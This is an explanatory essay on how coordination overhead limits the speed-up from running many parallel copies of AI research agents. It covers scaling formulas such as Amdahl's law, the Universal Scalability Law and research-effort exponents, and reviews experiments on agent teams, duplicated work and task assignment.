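# Coordination overhead among many parallel copies of AI research agents

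## The claim about thousands of AI researchers, and the terms needed to judge it

Many forecasts of what happens when AI companies automate their own research rest on some version of the claim that once an AI system can do a researcher's job, its developer can run thousands of copies of it, and research will go that much faster. The claim combines the fact that another copy of software costs little with the assumption that a thousand researchers working at once get about a thousand times as much done as one. The assumption needs examining because researchers who work at the same time have to divide the work, share their findings, combine the results and fix what doesn't fit together. The coordination overhead of a team of AI systems is the time and computing these tasks take, beyond the research itself.

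### Why copies are cheap, and who counts on them

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers and occupies a great many chips for a long time. Running a copy of the finished model takes far less computing power, because the copy only has to compute its next piece of text from the existing weights. The chips used for training can therefore run many copies at once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a developer with enough computing power to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. It estimates that this number will reach many millions within a few years.

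In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that a company would have to teach only one automated researcher and could then copy it. He expected the chips available in 2027 to support perhaps the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. When he wrote, a leading AI laboratory had a few hundred researchers and engineers.

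In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines powerful AI partly by how many copies can run at once. The resources used to train such a model can run millions of instances at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and the instances can pursue unrelated tasks or work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". Wen, Qiu and colleagues state the claim most plainly in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They built AI systems that do research on alignment (getting AI to behave as its developers intend), and say that thousands of these in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects the effect to reach well beyond AI, with a century of technological progress arriving in a decade once AI can substitute for human researchers.

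Forecasters who have worked through the numbers expect progress to increase by a much smaller factor than the number of researchers, while the claim taken literally implies that both increase by the same factor. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a tenfold acceleration from a million times more research effort, and calls that conservative if anything. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder. Their labour equals that of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirty times, or 1.5 million coders in all. In the story, this makes the company's algorithmic progress four times as fast as it would be without AI.

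Figures like these combine the number of copies with the speed of each. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, for 900 times the cognitive labour. Only the number of copies raises a question of coordination, because a researcher who thinks faster has no new colleagues to keep informed. A developer can also trade number for speed, with some loss of efficiency. *Situational Awareness* estimates that reducing the number of copies to a million could raise the speed of each from about five times human speed to about a hundred times. A developer whose copies keep getting in one another's way can therefore partly avoid the problem by running fewer, faster copies.

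A copy does not necessarily do as much work as a human researcher. The first systems able to automate AI research might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, Forethought estimates, ten million of them would at first do only as much cognitive work as a few thousand human experts.

The discount is mostly due to an expected shortage of computing power for experiments. Aschenbrenner and the five researchers in the interviews expect this shortage because adding researchers does not add chips, and researchers who share too few chips spend their time waiting. This limit is real but separate from coordination overhead. Aschenbrenner counts coordination among the advantages of automated researchers, because they could share context with one another much more fully than people can.

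Phil Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, is less confident in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that doubling the workers, machines and land can always at least double the output of goods, by repeating the same work, but a research team that repeats another team's work adds almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only to the extent that someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time, and combine the results. Trammell grants that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones. New instances can start with identical weights and the same background information, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. Some coordination overhead would still remain, and how much is an empirical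 question. The argument that many copies would lead to fast research also depends on premises about chips and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Agents, teams and shared code

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Token counts are the usual measure of how much work a model has done. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. A running copy can draw only on its weights and what is in this window, so its instructions, the files it has opened, the results it has seen and its own earlier reasoning must all fit. When the window fills up, some of that material has to be removed. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an Anthropic system that saves its plan to a separate memory early on, because it cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens and could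 lose the plan.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads its context and outputs a request for an action, such as running a command or editing a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the output to the context, and this repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the tools and memory, and in a team it also determines each agent's role and how messages pass between agents.

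A copy is one running instance of a model. Copies share the same weights but can hold different contexts. Two copies that start from the same instructions are nearly interchangeable, but after an hour of different experiments they no longer are. Each can then learn what the other has found only through text in a message, file or shared record.

Several agents working in parallel towards one goal are called a team, or in some sources a "swarm" or "multi-agent system". Commonly, a lead agent breaks the task into parts, writes instructions for worker agents (often called "subagents"), and combines their results. Each worker has its own context window, so the lead sees the workers' conclusions but not all the material behind them. The wording of the lead's instructions matters a great deal. Anthropic's engineers at first let the lead give assignments as short as "research the semiconductor shortage",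 and one worker looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The lead also waited for every worker in a batch to finish before continuing, so one slow search could delay the whole system. This idle time is also coordination overhead, even though no agent has made a mistake.

Other teams have no lead. Wen and colleagues' agents each work in their own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and they post findings to a shared forum and upload their code to common storage. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a much larger team of 1,000 agents working on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with a harness made up mainly of general-purpose tools and a shared database. The choice between a hierarchy and a group of equals matters because current models are not equally good at both. According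 to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool that takes a defined request and returns a defined answer, but struggle when they must work together as long-lived peers.

Most research on AI models consists of writing and running code, and teams of agents have adopted programmers' way of sharing it. A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. An agent usually makes changes on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect anyone else's files. Merging combines a branch with the main version, and a pull request is a proposal to merge that other agents or people can test and review before accepting. If two branches have changed the same lines in different ways, the software reports a conflict and someone has to decide between them. Two common precautions, which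 Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) calls hacky, are to give each agent its own working copy of the repository or to assign different files to different agents. Separate copies keep agents from disturbing one another while they edit, but the changes still have to be merged.

### Ten agents and one training script

Suppose a team of ten agents receives a script that trains a small language model in sixty minutes, and is asked to make the model reach the same accuracy in less time. People already use agents in similar ways. Fortune (2026) reported on autoresearch, a project in which an agent runs experiments to improve an AI model. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left it running overnight with instructions to improve one of his company's models. Trammell proposes giving this kind of problem to larger and larger groups of agents to see at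 what size adding more stops helping.

A single agent would test possible changes one at a time and keep the ones that work. Ten agents, each with its own chip and branch, can test ten at once. If every change were different and all the useful ones could be combined afterwards, the team would finish the list in a tenth of the time. In practice, it will lose some of that advantage in four ways.

Duplicated effort is work that repeats what another agent has done or is doing. Because the ten agents share weights and instructions, four of them may well begin by raising the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model), so the team runs four experiments and gets one result. Conflicting edits are changes that don't work together. Two agents might rewrite the same function, or a smaller model and a higher learning rate might each save time alone but make training fail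 in combination. Lost information is a finding that another agent needs but never receives. For example, an agent might discover that larger batches of data cause trouble only in the first five minutes of training, but write to the team that "larger batches do not help". Spreading errors are mistakes that other agents adopt and build on. If one agent measures its model on the wrong test data and reports a saving of ten minutes, the other nine might start their next experiments from its version.

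The obvious remedies add overhead of their own. Agents can announce their plans to avoid duplicating work, but reading the announcements takes up room in each agent's context window. If every agent reads a report from every other, ten agents require 90 readings a round and a thousand agents require 999,000. A lead agent reduces this to one report per worker, but everything the team has learned then has to fit into a single context window. Having a second agent repeat each measurement catches errors but deliberately duplicates work. For these reasons, a harness that suits ten agents may not suit a thousand.

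Suppose a single agent would need 50 hours to bring the script down to 45 minutes, and the team of 10 agents needs 12.5 hours. The speed-up is the single agent's time divided by the team's time for the same result, which here is 4. The parallelism penalty is the shortfall between this speed-up and the number of agents, 10. Growth economists express the penalty through an exponent, λ. Coordination overhead may not account for all of the shortfall, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Meanwhile, the additional agents have little to do, however well the harness organises them.

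### Finishing sooner and solving harder problems

In the example, the team does the same work one agent would have done, but finishes sooner. People also use teams for problems that a single agent would not solve, which Epoch AI treats as a separate benefit. Nobody can predict which approach to a hard problem will work, so it helps to try several at once. A team can also use more tokens than fit in one agent's context. Some systems have several instances each attempt the whole task, then draw the answer from their attempts. This deliberate repetition makes a correct answer more likely, but it saves time only when one of the attempts happens to succeed early.

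The two benefits call for different measurements. Suppose the ten agents bring the script down to 30 minutes, and a lone agent would never get there because its context fills up with failed attempts and its new ideas come to resemble its old ones. The team's result matters, but its speed-up is undefined because there is no single-agent time to divide by. Or suppose the team and the lone agent get one day each, and the team ends at 40 minutes and the lone agent at 50. That is a difference in quality after a fixed time. Calculating a speed-up would require knowing how much longer the lone agent would need to reach 40. The team saved 20 minutes and the lone agent 10, but concluding from this that the team works twice as fast would probably underestimate the speed-up, because the last few minutes of improvement are usually the hardest to find.

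Ten agents working for a day use about ten times as many tokens as one, and they may do better for that reason alone. An equal-token comparison gives the team and the single agent the same total number of tokens, so it tests whether organising the work as a team is worthwhile at that total. The claim about thousands of copies is more about speed than token use. A developer with spare chips might gladly run ten agents to get a result on Tuesday that one agent would deliver on Friday, even if half of their work were wasted. A team can therefore lose an equal-token comparison and still speed up research, as long as the wasteful copies don't take up chips that the experiments need.

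## The parallelism penalty and how it is expressed

In the training script example, ten agents took 12.5 hours to reach a result that one agent would have reached in 50, a fourfold speedup instead of a tenfold one. Engineers and economists have different formulas for this kind of loss. The formulas can give the same answer for a team of ten but very different answers for a team of a thousand.

### Time, efficiency and tokens

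The speed-up is S(N) = T(1)/T(N), where T(1) is the time one agent takes and T(N) is the time N agents take. In the example it is 4. Efficiency is the speed-up divided by the number of agents, here 4/10, or 40%. The penalty is the remaining 60%, equivalent to the work of six agents.

The team also uses more tokens. Ten agents working for 12.5 hours put in 125 agent-hours, against 50 for the lone agent. If every agent uses tokens at the same steady rate, the team uses 2.5 times as many, which is 1 divided by the efficiency. An equal-token comparison would let the lone agent run for 125 hours, by which time it should be well past the team's result. Any team with an efficiency below 100% should lose this comparison unless the lone agent gets stuck, for instance because its context window fills up. An equal-time comparison stops both sides after the same number of hours, and the team wins whenever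 its speed-up is above 1.

The two measures can differ widely. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents coding projects of twenty subtasks each, such as writing a library of mathematical functions. When the subtasks were assigned in advance and most depended on earlier ones, the teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast.

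### Amdahl's law: a fixed ceiling

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the indivisible part of a job limits what extra processors can do. His publication contained no equation, according to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), and others supplied one later. Suppose that a fraction p of the work divides evenly among N workers and the rest has to run on one. The team then needs (1−p) + p/N of the time a single worker would need, so

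S(N) = 1 / ((1−p) + p/N).

If a job takes one agent 1,000 hours and 95% of the work is divisible, a thousand agents can finish the divisible 950 hours in 57 minutes, but the rest still takes 50 hours. The speed-up is about 19.6. A hundred agents would already give 16.8, and no number of agents can bring it above 20.

Amdahl's law gives the maximum speed-up for a job of fixed size, assuming that workers share it perfectly and never need to coordinate. To test the law, Mieczkowski and colleagues built projects in which roughly 90%, 50% or 20% of the work could be divided among agents. For five agents, the law limits the speed-up to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 respectively. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the more divisible projects gained more from extra agents, as the law predicts. But even on the most divisible projects, the median speed-up was 2.19, below the limit of 3.6. GPT-5.2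 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of that shortfall, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short of the limit.

The researchers then let the agents decide among themselves who would do what. Across all projects the median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent working alone. The projects were as divisible as before, so the serial share of the work cannot explain the drop. The agents exchanged many more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything, so coordination overhead can explain it.

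*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adjusts for coordination overhead by multiplying N by an "orchestration efficiency" E between 0 and 1. If E is 0.5, ten agents count as five, and their speed-up on the 95% divisible job falls from 6.9 to 4.2. A thousand agents count as 500, but their speed-up falls only from 19.6 to 19.3. With a constant E, coordination hardly matters for large teams, where one would expect it to matter most. The adjustment works only if E shrinks as the team grows, which requires a rule for how fast it shrinks.

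Another objection to Amdahl's law is that it fixes the size of the job, and nobody would give a thousand agents a job sized for one. Gustafson's law lets the job grow with the number of agents. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) gives the resulting speed-up as σ + (1−σ)N, where σ is the serial share and N is the number of agents. For σ = 0.05 and a thousand agents, it is about 950. A laboratory with more agents would indeed run more experiments rather than finish the same ones faster. But the formula measures work done, and 950 times as many experiments bring 950 times the progress only if the additional ones are as promising as the first. Gunther also notes that linear speed-up has proved difficult to achieve in practice.

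### The Universal Scalability Law: an eventual decline

Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, extended Amdahl's law in 1993 to cover systems where the cost of coordination outgrows the work that new units add. His Universal Scalability Law is

S(N) = N / (1 + σ(N−1) + κN(N−1)).

The σ term stands for contention, the time workers lose queuing for something they share. For agents, this could be a single test server or a lead agent that merges one change at a time. The κ term stands for coherency, the work of keeping everyone's copy of the facts consistent. It grows with the number of ordered pairs of workers, N(N−1), which is also the number of readings needed for every agent to read every other agent's report. If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

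If σ is 0.05 and κ is 0.0001, the speed-up peaks at √((1−σ)/κ), or about 97 agents. With that many agents, the earlier 1,000-hour job takes about 70 hours, a speed-up of about 14. The divided work takes about 10 of those hours, queuing takes 50 and keeping everyone consistent takes another 10. With 1,000 agents, the divided work takes one hour, but queuing still takes 50 and consistency takes 100. The speed-up falls to about 6.6, slightly worse than with ten agents. Gunther compares the pairwise term to Brooks's law, Fred Brooks's observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

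The κ of 0.0001 is illustrative, since the law does not fix its value. Better organisation, such as sending all messages through a leader, can lower κ and move the peak outwards. But the peak varies with the inverse square root of κ, so moving it from about 97 agents to about 970 requires a hundredfold reduction in κ. A developer can also stop adding agents at the peak, or assign the spare ones to other projects. The predicted collapse would come from putting every agent on one tightly connected task, and a sensible developer would more likely see a plateau.

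Experiments have found peaks of this sort, at least in accuracy. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of agents built on Qwen2.5-72B answered exam questions in abstract algebra. Accuracy was 60.78% with two agents, 72.55% with four and 64.71% with eight. The pattern appeared even when context length was held constant, so the paper attributes the decline to coordination overhead rather than to the model's trouble with long texts. But the agents worked one after another in a chain, so adding agents could not save time, and the model is old. The result makes a peak more believable but doesn't show where a modern research team would reach one.

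### N^λ: gains without limit

Economists usually write the penalty as an exponent, λ. N parallel workers achieve as much as one worker running N^λ times as fast, so λ = 1 means there is no penalty and λ = 0 means extra workers add nothing. A thousand workers are equivalent to one worker running about 16 times as fast if λ is 0.4, 45 times if it is 0.55, and 126 times if it is 0.7.

The exponent comes from a line of growth models that goes back to *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). Earlier models predicted that an economy with more research effort would grow faster, but Charles Jones argued that evidence from industrialised countries contradicted this. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1997) models the flow of new ideas as proportional to R^λ·A^φ, where R is research effort and A is the stock of existing ideas. Jones and Williams called the loss from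 a λ below 1 the "stepping on toes effect", a counterpart to standing on the shoulders of earlier researchers.

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) describes two ways in which more research effort among rival firms leads to more duplication, known as the "stepping on toes" effect. Duplication can be accidental, as when two researchers who don't know of each other discover the same improvement to inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when companies race to patent a more powerful chip. Each firm is so small that it sees constant returns to its own research, and the loss from duplication appears only in the economy as a whole.

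A λ estimated from the history of human research is at best a rough guide to a team of AI copies. Agents run by one developer do not race each other for patents and can search a common record of what the others have tried, which should raise λ. But because they share weights, they tend to have the same ideas, and this should lower it.

The power law also has no ceiling. With λ at 0.4, every doubling of the team raises output by 32%, whether the team grows from one to two or from a million to two million. A thousandfold speed-up, enough to finish a three-year project in about a day, would take 32 million agents, which is not absurd given forecasts of many millions of copies. Trammell thinks this unlimited growth is implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the project, they could not do it in ten minutes with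 today's tools, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. He would cap the research effort a project can absorb at a level set by its parallelization technology, his term for whatever lets people or machines divide research and recombine the results.

The table gives the speed-up under each formula, using the values above.

| Formula | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
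|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, 95% divisible | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| Universal Scalability Law, σ = 0.05, κ = 0.0001 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.95 |
| N^0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 | 40 |
| N^0.55 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 45 | 158 |
| N^0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 126 | 631 |

Amdahl's law, the Universal Scalability Law and a power law of N^0.55, where N is the number of agents, predict fairly similar speedups for 100 agents. For 10,000 agents, the predictions range from slightly slower than a single agent (the Universal Scalability Law) to 158 times as fast (the power law).

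A measurement on one small team cannot settle which formula to use. The ten agents with the training script had a speed-up of 4. A power law fitted to that result gives λ = 0.6 and predicts a speed-up of 64 for a thousand agents, since each tenfold increase in team size multiplies the speed-up by four. Amdahl's law fitted to the same result gives a serial share of one sixth and predicts that no team will exceed a speed-up of 6. Only measurements at several team sizes, some of them large, could distinguish the two formulas.

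### Marginal and average λ

A power law has the same exponent everywhere. If output follows some other curve, λ depends on the team size at which one measures it. The average exponent from one worker up to N is log S(N)/log N. The marginal exponent at N is the percentage by which output rises when the team grows by 1%. For a job that is 95% divisible, Amdahl's law gives an average exponent of 0.43 at a thousand agents but a marginal exponent of only 0.02. Using 0.43 to predict the benefit of the next thousand agents would therefore greatly overestimate it.

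The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised this problem in an exchange with Tom Davidson of Forethought, who had lowered his median estimate of λ to about 0.4 and mentioned possible evidence for values as low as 0.2. Greenblatt applied these values to a company like OpenAI. If λ were 0.4 all the way down to one person, a thousand researchers and engineers of average skill would accomplish no more than one of them working 16 times as fast. At 0.2, that one person would need to be only four times as fast. Greenblatt found the first result very hard to believe and the second even crazier.

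He found the same exponent, λ = 0.4, quite reasonable at the margin. At that value, going from 100 researchers to 1,000 is equivalent to keeping the 100 and making each 2.5 times as fast. His own median estimate of λ for the margins likely to matter was about 0.55.

The exponent λ plausibly falls as a laboratory grows. The first few employees can take on separate jobs, such as collecting data and writing the training code, but a laboratory with hundreds of people has run out of obvious ways to divide the work. Suppose λ is 0.7 up to 100 researchers and 0.4 from there to 1,000. The first hundred are worth one researcher at 25 times the speed, and the other 900 multiply that by 2.5, for a total of 63. Applying N^0.4 to all thousand researchers would give only 16, about a quarter of that total, even though the marginal exponent is 0.4.

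Forecasts about many AI copies need the exponent for laboratories larger than today's, with which nobody has much experience. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine a laboratory with the same total computing power as a current one but fewer researchers and much less time to work in sequence. They argue that readers who expect it to make far less progress should expect large numbers of automated researchers to make far more. The comparison is useful because people have better intuitions about smaller laboratories than about enormous ones. It is weaker evidence about the effect of adding researchers alone, because the exponent may be lower above today's size than below it.

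### Shortages of chips and of easy ideas

Greenblatt came to suspect that he and Davidson were talking about different quantities. He meant how much less parallel labour achieves than the same labour done in sequence. He thought Davidson's λ might also include the effect of too little computing power, but he wasn't sure.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a λ of 0.6 and a separate exponent of 0.5 for the contribution of researchers' labour relative to computing power for experiments. After the parallelism penalty, 30 times as many researchers provide 30^0.6, or 7.7, times as much effective labour. Because the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up only 2.8 times. Making the existing researchers 30 times faster avoids the parallelism penalty but not the shortage of chips, and speeds progress up 5.5 times. Estimating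 λ from the 2.8-fold speedup as if coordination were the only constraint would give 0.3, half the value in the model.

An experiment can avoid mistaking a shortage of chips for poor coordination by giving every agent its own chips, so that computing power grows with the team. If the agents share a fixed number of chips instead, the time they spend waiting for a chip will look like contention and raise σ, even if the team is perfectly organised.

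The growing difficulty of finding new ideas must be separated from the parallelism penalty, because it slows even a researcher who works alone. Jones and Williams assign this effect to φ, the exponent on existing ideas, and keep it out of λ. Measuring a speed-up largely cancels the effect, unlike comparing progress after a fixed time, because the team and the lone agent start from the same point and have to reach the same target. Trammell wants experiments on growing populations of agents to separate the two effects. They are much harder to separate in historical records, where the number of researchers and the difficulty of their problems often rose together.

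## Duplicated effort

The "stepping on toes" effect that economists build into λ is largely the loss from duplicated work. Unlike a second loaf of bread, a second copy of a finding adds almost nothing, because everyone can use the first without using it up.

Some repetition is worthwhile, such as replicating a result to check it or giving several agents the same hard problem in case some fail. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) describes the usual practice in programming, which is to generate many candidate solutions and use tests to find a correct one. Both kinds of repetition work only if the attempts can differ. When an agent fails because of a false assumption that every copy of the model shares, ten attempts will probably fail in the same way, and a replication by another copy will probably confirm the mistake.

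### How many ideas a team covers

Suppose 100 agents each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, without knowing what the others have picked. The chance that no agent picks a particular idea is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the team covers about 63 ideas on average. In general, N agents choosing among M ideas cover M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N) of them on average.

If half the agents pick the same idea and the other half still choose at random, the team covers about 40 ideas. A team of 51 agents choosing at random would do as well, so the other 49 add nothing.

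Small teams duplicate little work. Ten agents choosing at random among 100 ideas cover 9.6 of them on average. A hundred agents cover 63, but a second hundred add only 23 more. If progress is proportional to the number of ideas covered, the average λ from one agent to 100 is 0.90, while the marginal λ at 100 is 0.58. Both figures assume that the list of ideas stays the same length. If it grows along with the team, 1,000 agents choosing among 1,000 ideas cover 632, so duplication still wastes about 37% of the team's effort but does not lower the marginal λ. Forecasts therefore need to consider whether a laboratory's agents multiply faster than its supply of ideas worth trying.

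The arithmetic also treats all ideas as equally good. If half the agents choose the same idea because it is the best one, the loss is smaller, particularly if they try different versions of it. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six AI research agents on 18 machine learning tasks and found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance. Focused exploration and fast early progress were associated with better results, though broad search tended to help where improvements were hard to find. But a narrow search does not necessarily duplicate work, since ten agents can all work on the learning rate without running the same experiment twice.

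### Why copies choose alike

Two copies of a model with the same harness and instructions differ at first only by chance, whereas two human researchers with the same assignment have different educations, habits and memories of the literature. Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance" in its August 2026 study of agent teams. It reports that when 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

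Agents waste little work when they choose the same name, but they can waste a lot when they choose the same project. Anthropic asked another team of agents to work together, with each agent creating something impressive. Over half of them built either ray tracers (programs that draw images by simulating light) or compilers that could compile their own code. Although the agents could talk to one another throughout, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and won't all be the same model. The copies in forecasts of automated research would also have different histories after a few days' work, but they would start out much like the agents in these experiments.

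The randomness in a language model's word choices may not be enough to make parallel copies work differently. *DPEPO* (2026) reports that repeated trials of one agent tend to converge on similar actions even when the output is made more random. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers, may be part of the reason. It strengthens whichever approach most reliably earns the reward, and nothing in the reward favours a second approach. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) examined a model trained to follow two lines of reasoning at once on mathematics problems and found that they were often paraphrases of each other.

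Showing that people would do better requires a human comparison. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ideas for products costing under $50 with ideas from language models. It converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the diversity of a set of ideas as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. The students' ideas scored 0.773. Ideas that GPT-4o wrote in long lists scored 0.679, and ideas from separate GPT-4o sessions, each asked for only one, scored 0.452. The separate sessions are the closest match to a team of copies that start work without communicating. A model writing a list has its earlier ideas in context, while a new copy starts again with the idea it is most likely to produce.

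*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences with ideas from nine models. For each paper, the models were given the titles and abstracts of a few earlier papers that probably inspired it, and were asked for a new idea. Connecting separate lines of work was the motivation for 12% of the published ideas and between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Extra reasoning further narrowed the range of ideas from the two models tested with it. The comparison somewhat favors people, because published papers have passed a selection that ordinary research ideas have not. Two proposals that both connect separate fields can also differ from each other. Still, the models' ideas clustered together in the kind of work that automated researchers would do.

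### A search for software flaws

In another task in Anthropic's August study, a team of agents seems to have kept duplication under control. The researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent judged whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, the researchers had independent agents search different sections of the code.

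With the model Mythos Preview, the team used 27 million tokens to find 266 flaws, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens to find 21, or about 310,000 per flaw. But the independent agents had been told to look only in the core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

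The team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, with 12 in common. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, though the team, which used four times as many tokens, found more than half of the flaws the independent agents found and missed the other nine.

The 27 million tokens presumably include those the team used on the forum, on reviews and on any flaw that two agents found separately. Since the team used no more tokens per flaw in the core directories than agents working alone, the benefits of coordination seem to have roughly offset its overhead there. The team also kept finding new flaws at a nearly constant rate, which it could not have done if its agents had increasingly been rediscovering old ones. Some of the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

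However, the independent agents did not duplicate much work either, because the researchers had divided the code among them in advance. The experiment therefore compares a division of labour that people imposed with one that agents worked out themselves. It had no third group that could search anywhere but not communicate, so it cannot separate the benefit of communicating from the benefit of searching freely. Flaws in 15 projects are also unusually easy to divide among agents, because there are many of them and an agent that misses one does not delay the others.

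### Sixteen agents and one bug

A project that is easy to divide at first can become harder to divide later. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked for two weeks with no lead, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile Linux.

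An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software accepted one claim, and the other agent had to choose again. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program, such as a database, to compile.

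The agents then got stuck trying to compile and run the Linux kernel. This was a single task that passed or failed as a whole, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents made no more progress than one. Claiming tasks didn't help, because the agents could see only one task to claim.

Carlini solved the problem with GCC, a compiler that was known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the files that the agents' compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those with GCC instead. Each agent could then work on different bugs in different files. Later the agents also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

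The episode is encouraging because a better test turned one task into many, with the same model and the same number of agents. But a person thought of the test, and it required a finished compiler to compare against. Researchers trying to do something new usually don't have a working version of it to use for comparison.

### Claims, assignments and mixed models

Carlini's claims prevented duplicates because the software enforced them. A claim is much weaker when it depends on other agents reading it. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, examined a run of CORAL, a system in which agents coordinate mainly through shared notes. The agents were rewriting libexpat, a program that reads XML files, in assembly language. Two of them started from the same version, added the same feature two minutes apart and received the same score. Both noticed the duplication, and one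 filed its version as an independent confirmation, although the automatic evaluator had already scored the other's nearly identical code. It then posted a note claiming the next feature to keep its teammates off it. The other agent had last checked the notes before this claim appeared, and built that feature too. Within 13 minutes, the two agents had duplicated two features. *CORAL* (2026), the paper that introduced the system, acknowledges that agents may forget to consult the shared memory.

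Removing duplicates afterwards saves readers of the results some time, but it does not widen the search. *TIDE* (2026) tried this with parallel agents that looked for problems in documents and code. The agents had converged on only a couple of distinct problems in each case, and removing the repeats could not recover a problem that no agent had found. Telling every agent after the first to look for less obvious problems did not solve this either, and in one of the two settings it made results worse. Telling an agent what had already been found worked better, but it takes longer because agents that wait for earlier findings no longer work fully in parallel.

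Assigning directions avoids the wait. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) proposes a single planning step in which the model lists broad directions, after which all the copies work in parallel, spread evenly over the list. Zhang and colleagues' own system repeats the planning, with a lead agent that reads a summary of results and gives each worker a new experiment. To test these assignments, they resumed several runs from saved points and withheld the lead's instructions from the workers. Progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by 10% to 84%, depending on the task and the starting point. In one run on libexpat, the lead had proposed three different features, but without its instructions the three workers all added the same feature, and none of them improved the score. The three workers also duplicated each other's work in both of the other runs. The lead used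 at most about half a percent of the tokens, so preventing this kind of duplication took little compute, at least with three workers.

A lead can also narrow the search, since it is a single model. Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmResearch*, forbade their lead to prescribe specific ideas, because otherwise it tended to get stuck on one family of them. The lead instead chose which earlier solution each worker should start from, whether the worker should refine it or look for a new approach, and what background or general guidance to give. They also kept workers from seeing all of one another's results. They argue that in systems with a common memory, every agent sees the best solution so far, drops what it was doing and tries to improve that one. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise attributes much of the loss of variety in group discussions to agents'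 influence on one another, and found less variety in groups dominated by an authority. Agents therefore need to share enough about their work to avoid accidental duplication, but not so much that they all imitate one another.

Zhang and colleagues' system, which uses specific assignments, finished ahead of SwarmResearch on every task they tried. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and most of the comparisons rest on one run each, so the results don't establish that the assignments made the difference. Withholding the instructions gave better evidence because it changed only the assignments.

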